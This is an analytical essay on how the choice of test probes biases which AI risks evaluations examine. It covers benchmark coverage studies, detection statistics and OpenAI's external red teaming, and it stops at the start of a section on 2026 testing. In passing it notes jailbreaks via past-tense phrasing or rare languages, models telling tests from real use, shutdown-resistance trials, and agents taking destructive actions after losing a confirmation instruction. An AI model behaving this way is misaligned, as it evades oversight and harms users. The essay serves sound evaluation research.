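# How the way probes are selected biases which AI risks get examined

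## How choosing the tests limits what an evaluation can find

An evaluation tests how an AI system behaves. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run evaluations, often before a system's release, to learn what harm the system could do. The tester gives the system questions, tasks or attacks, each called a probe, and records the response to each. Deliberately trying to make the system fail is called red teaming. To compare systems, testers often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method.

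A general-purpose model accepts any text a person can type, so evaluators have to choose which probes to try, and they will miss some problems. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training.

The evaluation budget, whether in probes, hours or dollars, keeps the selection small. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one research project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs in which AI agents carried out multi-step tasks, across nine models and nine benchmarks. That covered each task only once. Running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost roughly $320,000. Repetition matters because a model can handle a prompt safely once and fail on the same prompt later.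 In the experiments in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the measured failure rate was close to zero after a few tries per prompt and settled at a higher level only after a moderate number of repeats.

Testers also have little time. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside evaluators had. METR spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, warned that lower-budget tests may lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do, as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

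### The four selection rules

A selection rule is the procedure for choosing which probes go into the test. It may be a vote, an expert's choice, a price or an algorithm.

In a popular vote, many people rank or rate possible harms, and testers spend the budget on the harms that rank highest. Voters need no expertise, so a vote can bring in people who would suffer a harm but whom a laboratory would not have thought to ask. But people vote for harms they have heard of or can picture, and a ranking by total votes gives low priority to a harm that deeply worries a small group.

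Expert curation leaves the choice of tests to specialists, who write a benchmark or attack the system themselves. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six red-teaming exercises and found that expert teams faced fewer limits on time and computing power than crowds did; two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. But after a workshop in December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that a company choosing experts for a red team is already predicting how its model will affect the world, and that this prediction shapes who joins and which scenarios they test.

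A bounty program is a standing offer to pay for reports of specified kinds of flaw. The organisation that pays sets the prices and writes the scope, which lists the findings it accepts or refuses. Outside testers pick their own probes, but they have reason to look where they seem most likely to find a payable flaw for the hours they spend. Harms outside the scope therefore attract little effort, however serious they are, and so do flaws that take months to find but earn the tester only a week's pay.

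In automated generation, a program, now often another language model, writes the probes, and a second program usually scores the replies. This makes it easy to produce many probes. The common metric is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour, which counts the thousandth variant of a known attack as much as a new one. The scoring can also narrow the search. Feffer and colleagues note that the programs that flag offensive replies were trained on existing datasets, which contain only certain kinds of offence. When CSET later surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, more than half of the tools that run tests used AI to score the replies, and none had explicit provision for human scoring.

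### Three ways to miss a risk

A risk category is a named kind of harm or dangerous ability, such as discrimination or help with cyberattacks. Coverage measures what share of the categories on a stated list the probes test and how heavily they test each one. An evaluation can miss a risk in three ways, and more money does not fix all of them.

The plainest limit is a coverage gap, where nobody writes a probe for a category or writes too few to support any conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the dangers that twelve AI developers named in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to test for severe risks and respond to them. Eleven included cyberattacks in some form, and eleven included biological or chemical weapons. Two mentioned discrimination. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery also got less emphasis. These companies may well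 test for such harms under other policies, so the list is evidence of where their heaviest commitments lie, not a full inventory of their testing.

Academic work leans toward harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers on red teaming and related attacks by the kind of risk they studied. They found that 69 dealt only with disputed harms and 19 dealt only with harms that no context excuses, such as leaks of private information.

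Convergence is the tendency of separate testers or attack generators to settle on the same few topics or methods. It is harder to spot because the category still appears in the results with a respectable number beside it. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs came easily there. Areas that take longer to attack could go untested. The same can happen within a single category. A tester may log 500 probes for privacy leaks, all variations on one trick, and learn very little about the other ways a system gives away private data.

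The remaining problem is that a normal test is unlikely to show a rare failure, though the failure may happen often once many people use the system. A failure that turns up once in 1,000 conversations will probably not appear in a test of 100, but it will happen about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Let *p* be the probability that one probe in a category produces the failure, and assume that the outcome of each probe is independent of the others. A single probe then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* probes pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is what remains:

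1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who wants 95% confidence of catching the failure needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is close to −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. A failure that occurs once in 100 probes takes about 300 probes to catch, and one that occurs once in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for judging the safety of whole AI systems, both give the exact figures, 299 and 2,995.

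Medical researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse, calling it the rule of three. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a given side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise clinical studies, warns them not to conclude that a treatment is harmless just because researchers detected no adverse events, and to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

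AI benchmarks are often small by this standard. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would still pass all 520 59% of the time. Shrinking a benchmark makes rare failures even harder to find. Hugging Face describes how researchers cut a general-knowledge benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 while keeping the score accurate to about 2%. The smaller set works well for estimating an average, but 100 probes have less than a 10% chance of showing a one-in-1,000 failure, which 14,000 would almost certainly have caught.

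Suppose a tester has 1,000 probes to divide among four risk categories. The system fails on 5%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% of probes in these categories, but the tester does not know this. The tester could allocate the probes by popular concern, which in this example favours the most frequent failure, or divide them equally. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Category | Failure rate | Probes, split by popularity | Chance of detection | Probes, split equally | Chance of detection | Probes for 95% confidence |
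|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 700 | about 100% | 250 | about 100% | 59 |
| B | 1% | 200 | 87% | 250 | 92% | 299 |
| C | 0.5% | 90 | 36% | 250 | 71% | 598 |
| D | 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 250 | 22% | 2,995 |

Category A needed 59 probes and got 700. The other 641 would make the estimate of how often A fails more precise, but they barely increase the chance of detecting that it fails at all. Moving most of them to other categories doubles the odds of detecting the failure in C and raises the odds for D from negligible to low. The chance of catching all four failures in the same test rises from 0.3% to about 15%.

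Splitting the probes equally still leaves D undetected more than half the time. Even if the tester gave D all 1,000 probes, the chance of detecting it would be only 63%, and 95% confidence in every category would take 3,951 probes. Researchers have ways to forecast rare failures from limited tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance of encountering a kind of failure that testing has not yet found.

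Nobody thought of category E, so it gets no probes. With *n* = 0, the formula gives a detection chance of zero for any failure rate, even if the total budget is a million probes.

All of this assumes independence, which convergence undermines. Test writers tend to produce families of prompts from a few templates, so a model that passes one member of a family will probably pass the others. Kaur corrects for this with a standard method from survey statistics, dividing the number of probes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 250 probes in category C are equivalent to about 74 independent ones. As a rough approximation, this lowers the chance of catching C's failure from 71% to 31%.

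Counting trials takes even more care when attacks are interactive. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each building on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial.

### What a clean result describes

Suppose the popularity-minded tester reports that ten probes in category D found no problems. *R-BED* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean probes as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This bound is 26% for ten probes and 1.2% for 250, so a report of no failures is of little use unless it includes the number of probes.

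The bound holds only for probes chosen in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that people can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data. A tester who sends 10,000 English prompts and sees no failures has learned a lot about English prompts, but if the failures all occur in a language the tester never used, the result puts no limit on how often they happen. Kaur argues more generally that failures may occur on inputs that the test almost never samples but users send constantly, in which case a test of any size that finds no failures is compatible with a very high failure rate in use. To apply the result to actual use, the tester needs some reason to think that the probes resemble the inputs the system will receive.

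That resemblance is doubtful for at least two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Kaur compared their prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. But most of those queries were ordinary, and the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how well they do this.

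The selection rule also affects *p* itself. A failure rate depends on both the system and how it is tested, and a skilled attacker may trigger in one afternoon a failure that a fixed list of questions would almost never trigger. This is the best argument for paying for skilled testers instead of more tests. In Kaur's illustration, a single failed attempt by an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the failure rate in question is 0.1%. If the same campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would be much weaker evidence. Testers therefore need to know how often their method succeeds against both an acceptable model and one known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models known to have the ability for reference,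 but that almost none report how often their method succeeds against them.

CSET compares red teaming to hiring burglars to test a bank vault. If a team with lockpicks fails to get in, the bank learns that the vault resists lockpicks, but not whether a caller could persuade an employee to open it. A successful break-in proves there is a weakness however the team was chosen, so biased test selection weakens the evidence from tests a system passes much more than the evidence from tests it fails.

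### When an uneven split is right

Equal shares are a sensible default for testers who know only the categories' names, but testers usually know more. If one failure in category D does 50 times the damage of one failure in category A, the two categories carry the same expected harm per use, since 0.1% × 50 equals 5% × 1. Giving A 70 times as many probes is then hard to defend.

More severe harms also require more evidence of safety. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. The regulator needs 915 clean probes before accepting the lower rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator needs 9,204. Grave and rare harms should therefore get the largest share of probes, which is close to the opposite of the popularity split in the example.

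Likelihood matters too, and testers can learn about it as they go. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested this approach on 824 recorded runs of an AI agent handling 70 airline customer-service scenarios. It scored each scenario's severity from 1 (looking up information) to 5 (an irreversible action). Its method chose each new run using that score, the scenario's features and the failures seen so far. With 50 runs, it found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that could have been found with perfect hindsight, while an equal split across scenarios found 25%. Much of the difference arose because the equal split used a third of its runs on the 24 scenarios that never failed.

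The gain is real but depends on the goal and the material. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury counted every severe failure, including repeats in the same scenario, so a method that returns to a known weak spot scores well without widening coverage. Severe failures were also so plentiful that a tester with hindsight could have filled all 50 runs with failures of the highest score. In category D, by contrast, a tester who follows observed failures would almost certainly see ten passes in the first ten probes and have no sign that more were needed. Only a severity score assigned beforehand would give the tester a reason to continue.

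## What expert-written benchmarks cover: six test sets held against a European code

Experts who write a benchmark decide what it can reveal before any model takes it. Unlike a red teamer working on a live system, they cannot follow up on a strange reply. But benchmark questions are usually public, so anyone can count how many deal with each risk. Finding the gaps also requires a list of the risks the benchmark should cover.

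*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from European regulation. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risks", meaning severe threats across the Union to public health, safety, democracy or the environment. A Code of Practice turns those duties into concrete commitments. The duties took effect in August 2025. According to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), the AI Office could begin enforcing them in August 2026.

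The Code lists 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do). The capabilities include offensive cyber skills, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, long-range planning, evading human oversight and self-replication. The propensities include discriminatory bias, lawlessness, power-seeking and hallucination (stating false or unsupported things as fact). The list is not exhaustive, so a benchmark that covered all 22 items could still miss other relevant capabilities or propensities.

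### Choosing and sorting the questions

Prandi and colleagues went through the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks that these developers use. They dropped tests of pure coding or mathematics and kept five sets whose questions might bear on the Code's list:

- MMLU, with 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects
- BBQ, with 58,492 questions that probe for social stereotypes
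- CommonsenseQA, with 10,962 questions on everyday reasoning
- BIG-Bench Hard, with 6,511 questions from tasks that models used to find difficult
- TruthfulQA, with 790 questions that invite a false answer

The researchers added a sixth set, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), although it did not appear in the developers' documents. They wanted to see whether this newer test, with 2,500 very hard academic questions written by subject experts, would fit the Code better.

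That made 194,955 questions, far too many to label by hand, so a language model labelled them. To choose the model, researchers with backgrounds in AI safety, ethics and regulatory compliance labelled a sample of 597 questions, marking every capability and propensity that each one tested. Three models then labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Gemini then labelled the whole collection, often giving one question several labels.

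| Item in the Code | Questions | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 | 0.3% |
| Offensive cyber skills | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 0.01% |
| Power-seeking | 15 | 0.01% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% |
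| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Two propensities that concern several AI systems at once, collusion and conflict, also got no questions.

These counts come from the second version of the paper. Two other headline figures for the same study are in circulation, 61.6% for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. The paper's breakdown by test set shows that each is an average of six percentages, one per set, and that each percentage is a share of all the questions in that set. The figures have been wrongly described as shares of the questions relevant to the Code. Averaging this way keeps MMLU's size from determining the result, but it also gives TruthfulQA's 790 questions as much weight as MMLU's 115,700.

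### What the labels count

The large question counts overstate how well the benchmarks cover these risks. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to a factual question is labelled a hallucination, but a model that gives the wrong date for a treaty may simply not know it. Another 738 come from TruthfulQA, which was designed to test for hallucination. The 813 questions on misalignment with human values are mostly philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, which a model can answer perfectly regardless of how it behaves.

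The problem gets worse when Prandi and colleagues add up the items under each of the Code's four systemic risks. The Code does not say which capabilities and propensities feed into which risk, so the researchers drew up that mapping themselves. They report 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. But the manipulation figure includes every question on hallucination and bias, and the total counts a question once for each label it carries. Only 642 questions test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly. The collection therefore hardly tests manipulation, even though the 88.2% makes it look like the best-tested of the four risks.

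The 0.4% figure overstates how well the benchmarks cover loss of control. Of the 844 questions it counts, 813 are about misalignment, and most of those come from philosophy exams.

### How much depends on the six sets

The counts support a narrower claim than Prandi and colleagues' conclusion that current evaluation neglects the most dangerous capabilities. Most of these sets exist to measure knowledge or reasoning, and a lack of cyberattack questions in a general-knowledge exam is little evidence of whether people test for cyberattacks elsewhere.

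The headline shares depend heavily on which test sets are included. Removing MMLU lowers hallucination's share from more than half of the questions to about 23%, and removing BBQ lowers bias's share from 29% to about 1%. The field's apparent focus on each of these risks is therefore largely due to a single large benchmark.

The pool of 23 benchmarks included one from SecureBio, an organisation that specialises in biological risk, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported using it. It was not among the final six, though it seems a better match for the Code than CommonsenseQA. The shortage of questions on biological threats is therefore partly a result of the selection.

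The check on the labelling is weak for rare categories. The whole collection has only 31 questions labelled as testing offensive cyber skills, so a sample of 597 had roughly a 10% chance of including even one. The kappa scores are evidence that Gemini labels hallucination and bias questions about as the experts do, but almost no evidence of whether it would recognise a question on self-replication. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would remain even if there were a good deal of labelling error. They are probably right, but the better reason is that it is hard to see how a multiple-choice exam question could test whether a model hides its actions from a monitor.

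At least one label looks wrong for many questions. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (74%) as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. In the breakdown by test set, no question in the other five has that label. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of closed-ended academic questions with a single correct answer, and it is not clear how solving one would reveal a harmful tendency. Only 30 of its questions were in the human-labelled sample. The apparent error matters because this label accounts for more than half of the 1.7% coverage for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

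The six sets are still not evidence of safety. If a developer offered high scores on them as proof that a model posed no systemic risk, the table above would be a good rebuttal. Prandi and colleagues note that companies also commission specialised tests from outside groups, often confidentially, and object that these tests are not part of the standard public record. That objection is fair, and it concerns what outsiders can verify, which may be much less than what developers test.

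### A wider search: 210 safety benchmarks

A better guide to what experts choose when safety is their purpose is a collection of benchmarks that set out to measure it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with preprints, and coded 210 such benchmarks by hand. They sorted them by how well researchers already understood the risk:

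- 170 test known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts for getting around a model's safety training.
- 33 look for new forms of a risk that researchers already expect, for example by automatically varying known attacks.
- Five bring in problems that other research fields have documented but safety tests usually ignore, such as how a model copes with data unlike its training data.
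- Two found behaviour that nobody had anticipated. One used a language model to write the tests, and the other let several models interact.

In the 210-benchmark review, 81% of the benchmarks check for failures that somebody had already described. Prandi and colleagues saw the same tendency in their six sets, which they thought were better at catching past failures than at anticipating new ones. But the review cannot confirm the specific gaps they found, because tests of help with cyberattacks and tests of offensive language could both fall under known risks, and the review did not count them separately.

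Part of the imbalance comes from the format. Benchmark writers set the questions and the scoring rule in advance, so they need to know what failure looks like, and we shouldn't expect most benchmarks to test for surprises. The 81% is also approximate, because Yu and colleagues stopped collecting when further benchmarks no longer showed them new patterns. That is a good way to find the kinds of benchmark that exist but a poor way to estimate how common each kind is, and they describe their counts as indicative.

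The findings on severity are harder to dismiss. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and most report just the proportion of tests a model passed. Of those 36, only 14 give a principled justification for their levels. The other 22 rely on their developers' judgment or a language model's ratings, or give no reason.

That proportion also doesn't show how often each problem would come up in use. In one benchmark that the review examined, GPT-4 Turbo refused 65% of prompts for sexual content and 68% of prompts about violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates by how often each subject occurred in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, where sexual content made up 5.9% of queries and violence or extremism 0.8%. They estimated about 21 unwanted replies per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 2.5 for violence or extremism,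 so two similar scores can correspond to very different amounts of exposure. The calculation assumes that real queries are as likely to produce unwanted replies as the benchmark's prompts, and it leaves out severity, so it cannot settle which category deserves more probes.

Experts can build such information into a benchmark from the start. As a demonstration, Yu and colleagues wrote a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. They took the relative frequency of different problems from survey data and based severity on a clinical assessment scale, with experts setting the numerical weights. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was still about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, chiefly because the researchers estimated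 that far more teenagers take such conversations to ChatGPT. The usage figures are rough, and the researchers still chose the topic themselves, although the frequencies of problems within it came from outside the team.

### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

The Code's most neglected items mostly concern what a system does when it can act on its own. Quizzes test this poorly, so the natural place to look is the newer benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 of these benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, and recorded which of ten risks each one mainly targeted, sometimes more than one.

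| Risk | Benchmarks with this as a main target |
|---|---|
| Harm from several agents interacting | 9 |
| Corrupted memory or stored information | 7 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 5 |
| Mistakes in using tools | 5 |
| Carrying out harmful requests | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in ways that break implied limits | 4 |
| Damage to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
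| Unreliable or inconsistent behaviour | 0 |

Six benchmarks here cover loss of human control, a category that was nearly empty in the six older sets. All six benchmarks date from 2025 or 2026. One of them, RepliBench, has 86 tasks that test whether an agent can copy itself to other computers, one of the capabilities that scored zero against the Code. Another tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials to see whether they would resist being shut down. Experts had evidently noticed the gap and started to fill it, but developers do not necessarily run these benchmarks before a release.

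By contrast, reliability had 36,000 questions in the older sets but has no dedicated benchmark among the 40. The two studies use the word differently. *Bench-2-CoP* counted questions where a model's performance might vary across subjects or drop on difficult problems. For agents, Li and colleagues looked for tests of whether a system behaves the same way when someone rephrases a request, or whether one early mistake spreads through a long task. Seven benchmarks touch on this. Prandi and colleagues had noted a similar gap in their own collection, where no set systematically checked whether a model would give the same answer on a different day.

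A category with several benchmarks can also have a large gap. Memory has seven benchmarks, and the six devoted to it all involve an attacker who plants false or malicious information. None covers a more ordinary failure, in which software condenses an agent's record of its work because it has grown too long, and an instruction such as "confirm before acting" is lost from the summary. Li and colleagues report that this has happened in practice and that the agents went on to take destructive actions. Similarly, the benchmarks on damage to surroundings deal almost entirely with robots in simulated homes and leave out damage to digital systems.

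In 34 of the 40 benchmarks, the agents also act in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a controlled set of tools, and only one benchmark runs on live systems. There are good reasons for this, such as preventing an agent from replicating itself on the open internet. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a category has nine sandboxed benchmarks, all nine could share this weakness.

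Li and colleagues also tested whether the choice of benchmark affects how safe a model appears. They compared 12 models on four benchmarks covering harmful requests, hidden instructions and the breaking of implied limits. If the benchmarks all measured general safety, they would rank the models in a similar order. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for full agreement, was 0.10, no better than random rankings would give. Grok 4.20 did worst on the benchmark for harmful requests, with an unsafe score of 74%, but best on one of the two for hidden instructions, where 40% of attacks succeeded. On the same two benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe score of 6% and an attack success rate of 100%.

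The W value probably overstates the disagreement. On the second benchmark for hidden instructions, ten of the 11 models in the calculation never failed and the other failed 2% of the time, so the ranking tells us almost nothing about how the models differ and lowers the measured agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time on the first benchmark for hidden instructions and never on the second. A developer who ran only the second, with 50 probes, could truthfully report testing for hidden instructions and finding no failures.

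One researcher made the initial assignments in the matrix, and three language models then flagged entries for a second look. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not replace having a second person code the benchmarks independently. A reader might reasonably move one or two benchmarks between categories, but that would not change the overall distribution much, except perhaps for the category that has no benchmarks.

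### Paying experts for questions that models fail

Experts also respond to what an organiser rewards, as with *Humanity's Last Exam*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI development, created it because leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU and similar tests, too high for the tests to show which model was best. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* invited experts in all fields to contribute, offering co-authorship of the resulting paper and a share of $500,000. According to Scale AI, the top 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed.

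Several leading models attempted each question before any human reviewer saw it. To pass, a question that called for an exact answer had to be one the models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question had to be one on which they did no better than guessing. Reviewers with graduate-level training then gave feedback on the questions that passed, and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection.

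This is a sensible way to build a hard exam, and the organisers presented it as one. The version published in *Nature* is titled *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). But the filter selects for difficulty, which has no fixed relation to danger. It can keep a question about an obscure point in classical philology and reject one about a common and harmful mistake because one of the models happened to answer it correctly.

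For dangerous knowledge, the filter works backwards. If models can already answer a question that would help someone carry out an attack, a safety tester needs to know, but the filter removes the question. It keeps the questions that models can't answer, and these show the models to be harmless on those points. The issue hardly arose in practice because the organisers also ruled out questions about weapons, as The Express Tribune reported. Some people thought such questions too dangerous for AI to study. The exclusion is defensible for a public dataset, but it means the exam was never meant to cover one of the gravest risk categories.

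The prizes gave contributors the same incentive. One contributor, who posts as sweenesm, described choosing a subject where researchers had corrected false ideas in the published literature, expecting models to get it wrong. The organisers did not accept that question, and one person's account cannot show how others chose theirs, but the rules encourage this kind of strategy. The prizes offered no reward for asking about a neglected harm. Bounty programs have the same problem, since the flaws that earn a payment may not match the incidents people record.

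The filter also made low scores almost certain, because the organisers had removed the questions that models got right. Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly in the final round of testing before launch, and even those few correct answers may have been partly luck.

Prandi and colleagues nonetheless praise the exam as a template for benchmarks that would fit the Code, largely because of those 1,852 doubtful labels. The recruitment method might well be worth copying. An organiser could offer the same prizes for good tests of oversight evasion or self-replication, and reserve a share of the money for each item on the Code's list that has no questions yet. The entry rule would have to change, though, because a test of a dangerous capability needs to keep the tasks that models can already do.

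## Experts recruited by a developer: OpenAI's outside red teams

Red teamers can follow up on a strange reply, so they are well suited to finding problems that no benchmark covers yet. But when a developer recruits them and tells them where to look, it has already done much of the selection before they write any probes.

OpenAI has recruited outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes the procedure in enough detail to show where a risk can be left out of testing.

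### From a list of areas to a repeatable test

OpenAI starts by choosing which areas to test, and its internal teams generally make the first selection because they have seen the early results and know what to expect of the model. They consider where its abilities may have grown, where content-policy problems arose with earlier models, and how people are likely to use the product. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis about what the harm is, who would suffer it, and who or what would cause it.

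Ahmad and colleagues list 16 areas as examples, including cybersecurity, medicine, law, elections, persuasion and a model's ability to copy itself. OpenAI's priorities vary by product. For GPT-4 they included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking, while misleading pictures and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3. Outside testers can add areas once they start, but OpenAI has no reason to recruit a specialist in a risk that is missing from the initial list, so finding that risk depends on someone who came to test something else.

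OpenAI uses the list to decide whom to recruit. It looks for people with specialist knowledge or experience of attacking systems, academic groups and professional red-teaming firms. Many of these testers have research or business interests that benefit from early access to a model. Ahmad and colleagues treat this as a problem of fairness to competitors, but those interests could also influence which probes a tester finds worth trying.

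OpenAI then decides which version of the system the testers get. Each version hides something:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Underlying abilities and new kinds of risk | Abilities that later training brings out, and how the finished product behaves |
| Pre-release model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | Protections that OpenAI has yet to add |
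| Pre-release model with model and system safeguards | How well the protections work together | Monitoring and enforcement that start only after release |
| Released product | How the system behaves for users | The chance to fix a flaw before users meet it |

Findings on an early version may also be out of date by the time OpenAI reads them. OpenAI can reasonably set them aside if someone repeats the tests on the newer version, but otherwise the flaws may still be there.

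The instructions narrow the search further, sometimes on purpose. Testers doing exploratory work often get open-ended instructions, but in structured work OpenAI may specify the areas to test, the attackers to imagine and the format of the report. The software also affects what testers try, since a chat window encourages exploration while a data-labelling form steers them towards specific tasks. Testers usually record the prompt or conversation, the type of problem, a risk level and their reasons for it. A harm that builds up over weeks, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, is hard to report in that format.

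After the campaign, OpenAI checks each example against its policies. If a policy applies, staff decide whether the model broke it. If none applies, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The company has the final say, so it can drop a risk at this stage even after an expert has documented it.

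In the last step, OpenAI turns findings into automated tests that it can run again on later models. A language model writes more prompts like the testers' own, and a classifier scores the results. With DALL-E 3, open-ended testing exposed gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm imagery, and OpenAI built automated tests for "selected subdomains". Ahmad and colleagues don't explain how the company selected them. Automated tests are cheaper to repeat than outside red teaming, so a finding that never becomes a test may go unchecked in the next model unless somebody thinks of it again.

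The procedure can also reveal problems nobody expected. While testing GPT-4o's speech features, red teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI used the red teamers' recordings to develop safeguards and a test for departures from the preset voice.

### Who the testers were

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in 2023, describes recruitment in unusually open terms. The company began recruiting in August 2022 and engaged more than 50 experts, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, economics, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose the areas partly because earlier AI systems had shown problems there and partly because users were increasingly interested in them. Both criteria favour risks for which some evidence already exists.

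OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers favoured people with advanced degrees or industry experience, and that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values, and that its recruitment had probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

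A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own testing, so the admission is credible. But it is a judgment about likely bias, and OpenAI did not compare these testers with a different group. The testing also covered a fairly wide range of subjects. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, a possibility OpenAI called speculative at the time. A panel of ordinary users might well have given that test a low priority.

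The repeatable tests seem to cover a narrower range of risks. OpenAI built internal measurements for categories in its content policy, such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and also measured hallucination. Its list of risks included economic impacts and overreliance on the model, but it is hard to see how scoring single replies could measure either.

OpenAI later recruited more widely for GPT-4o, working with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to its *GPT-4o System Card*. OpenAI reported that 65 of them tried near-final versions through the phone app in the final phase, so that they would experience the model as users would. Wider recruitment partly corrects the Western bias, but it does not change who draws up the first list of areas to test, and a tester from a new country may still receive familiar categories.

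### What outside experts test in 2026

By 2026, some outside testing had become much more specialised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by three organisations that focused on how the model behaves when it acts on its own or when someone tries to hijack it.

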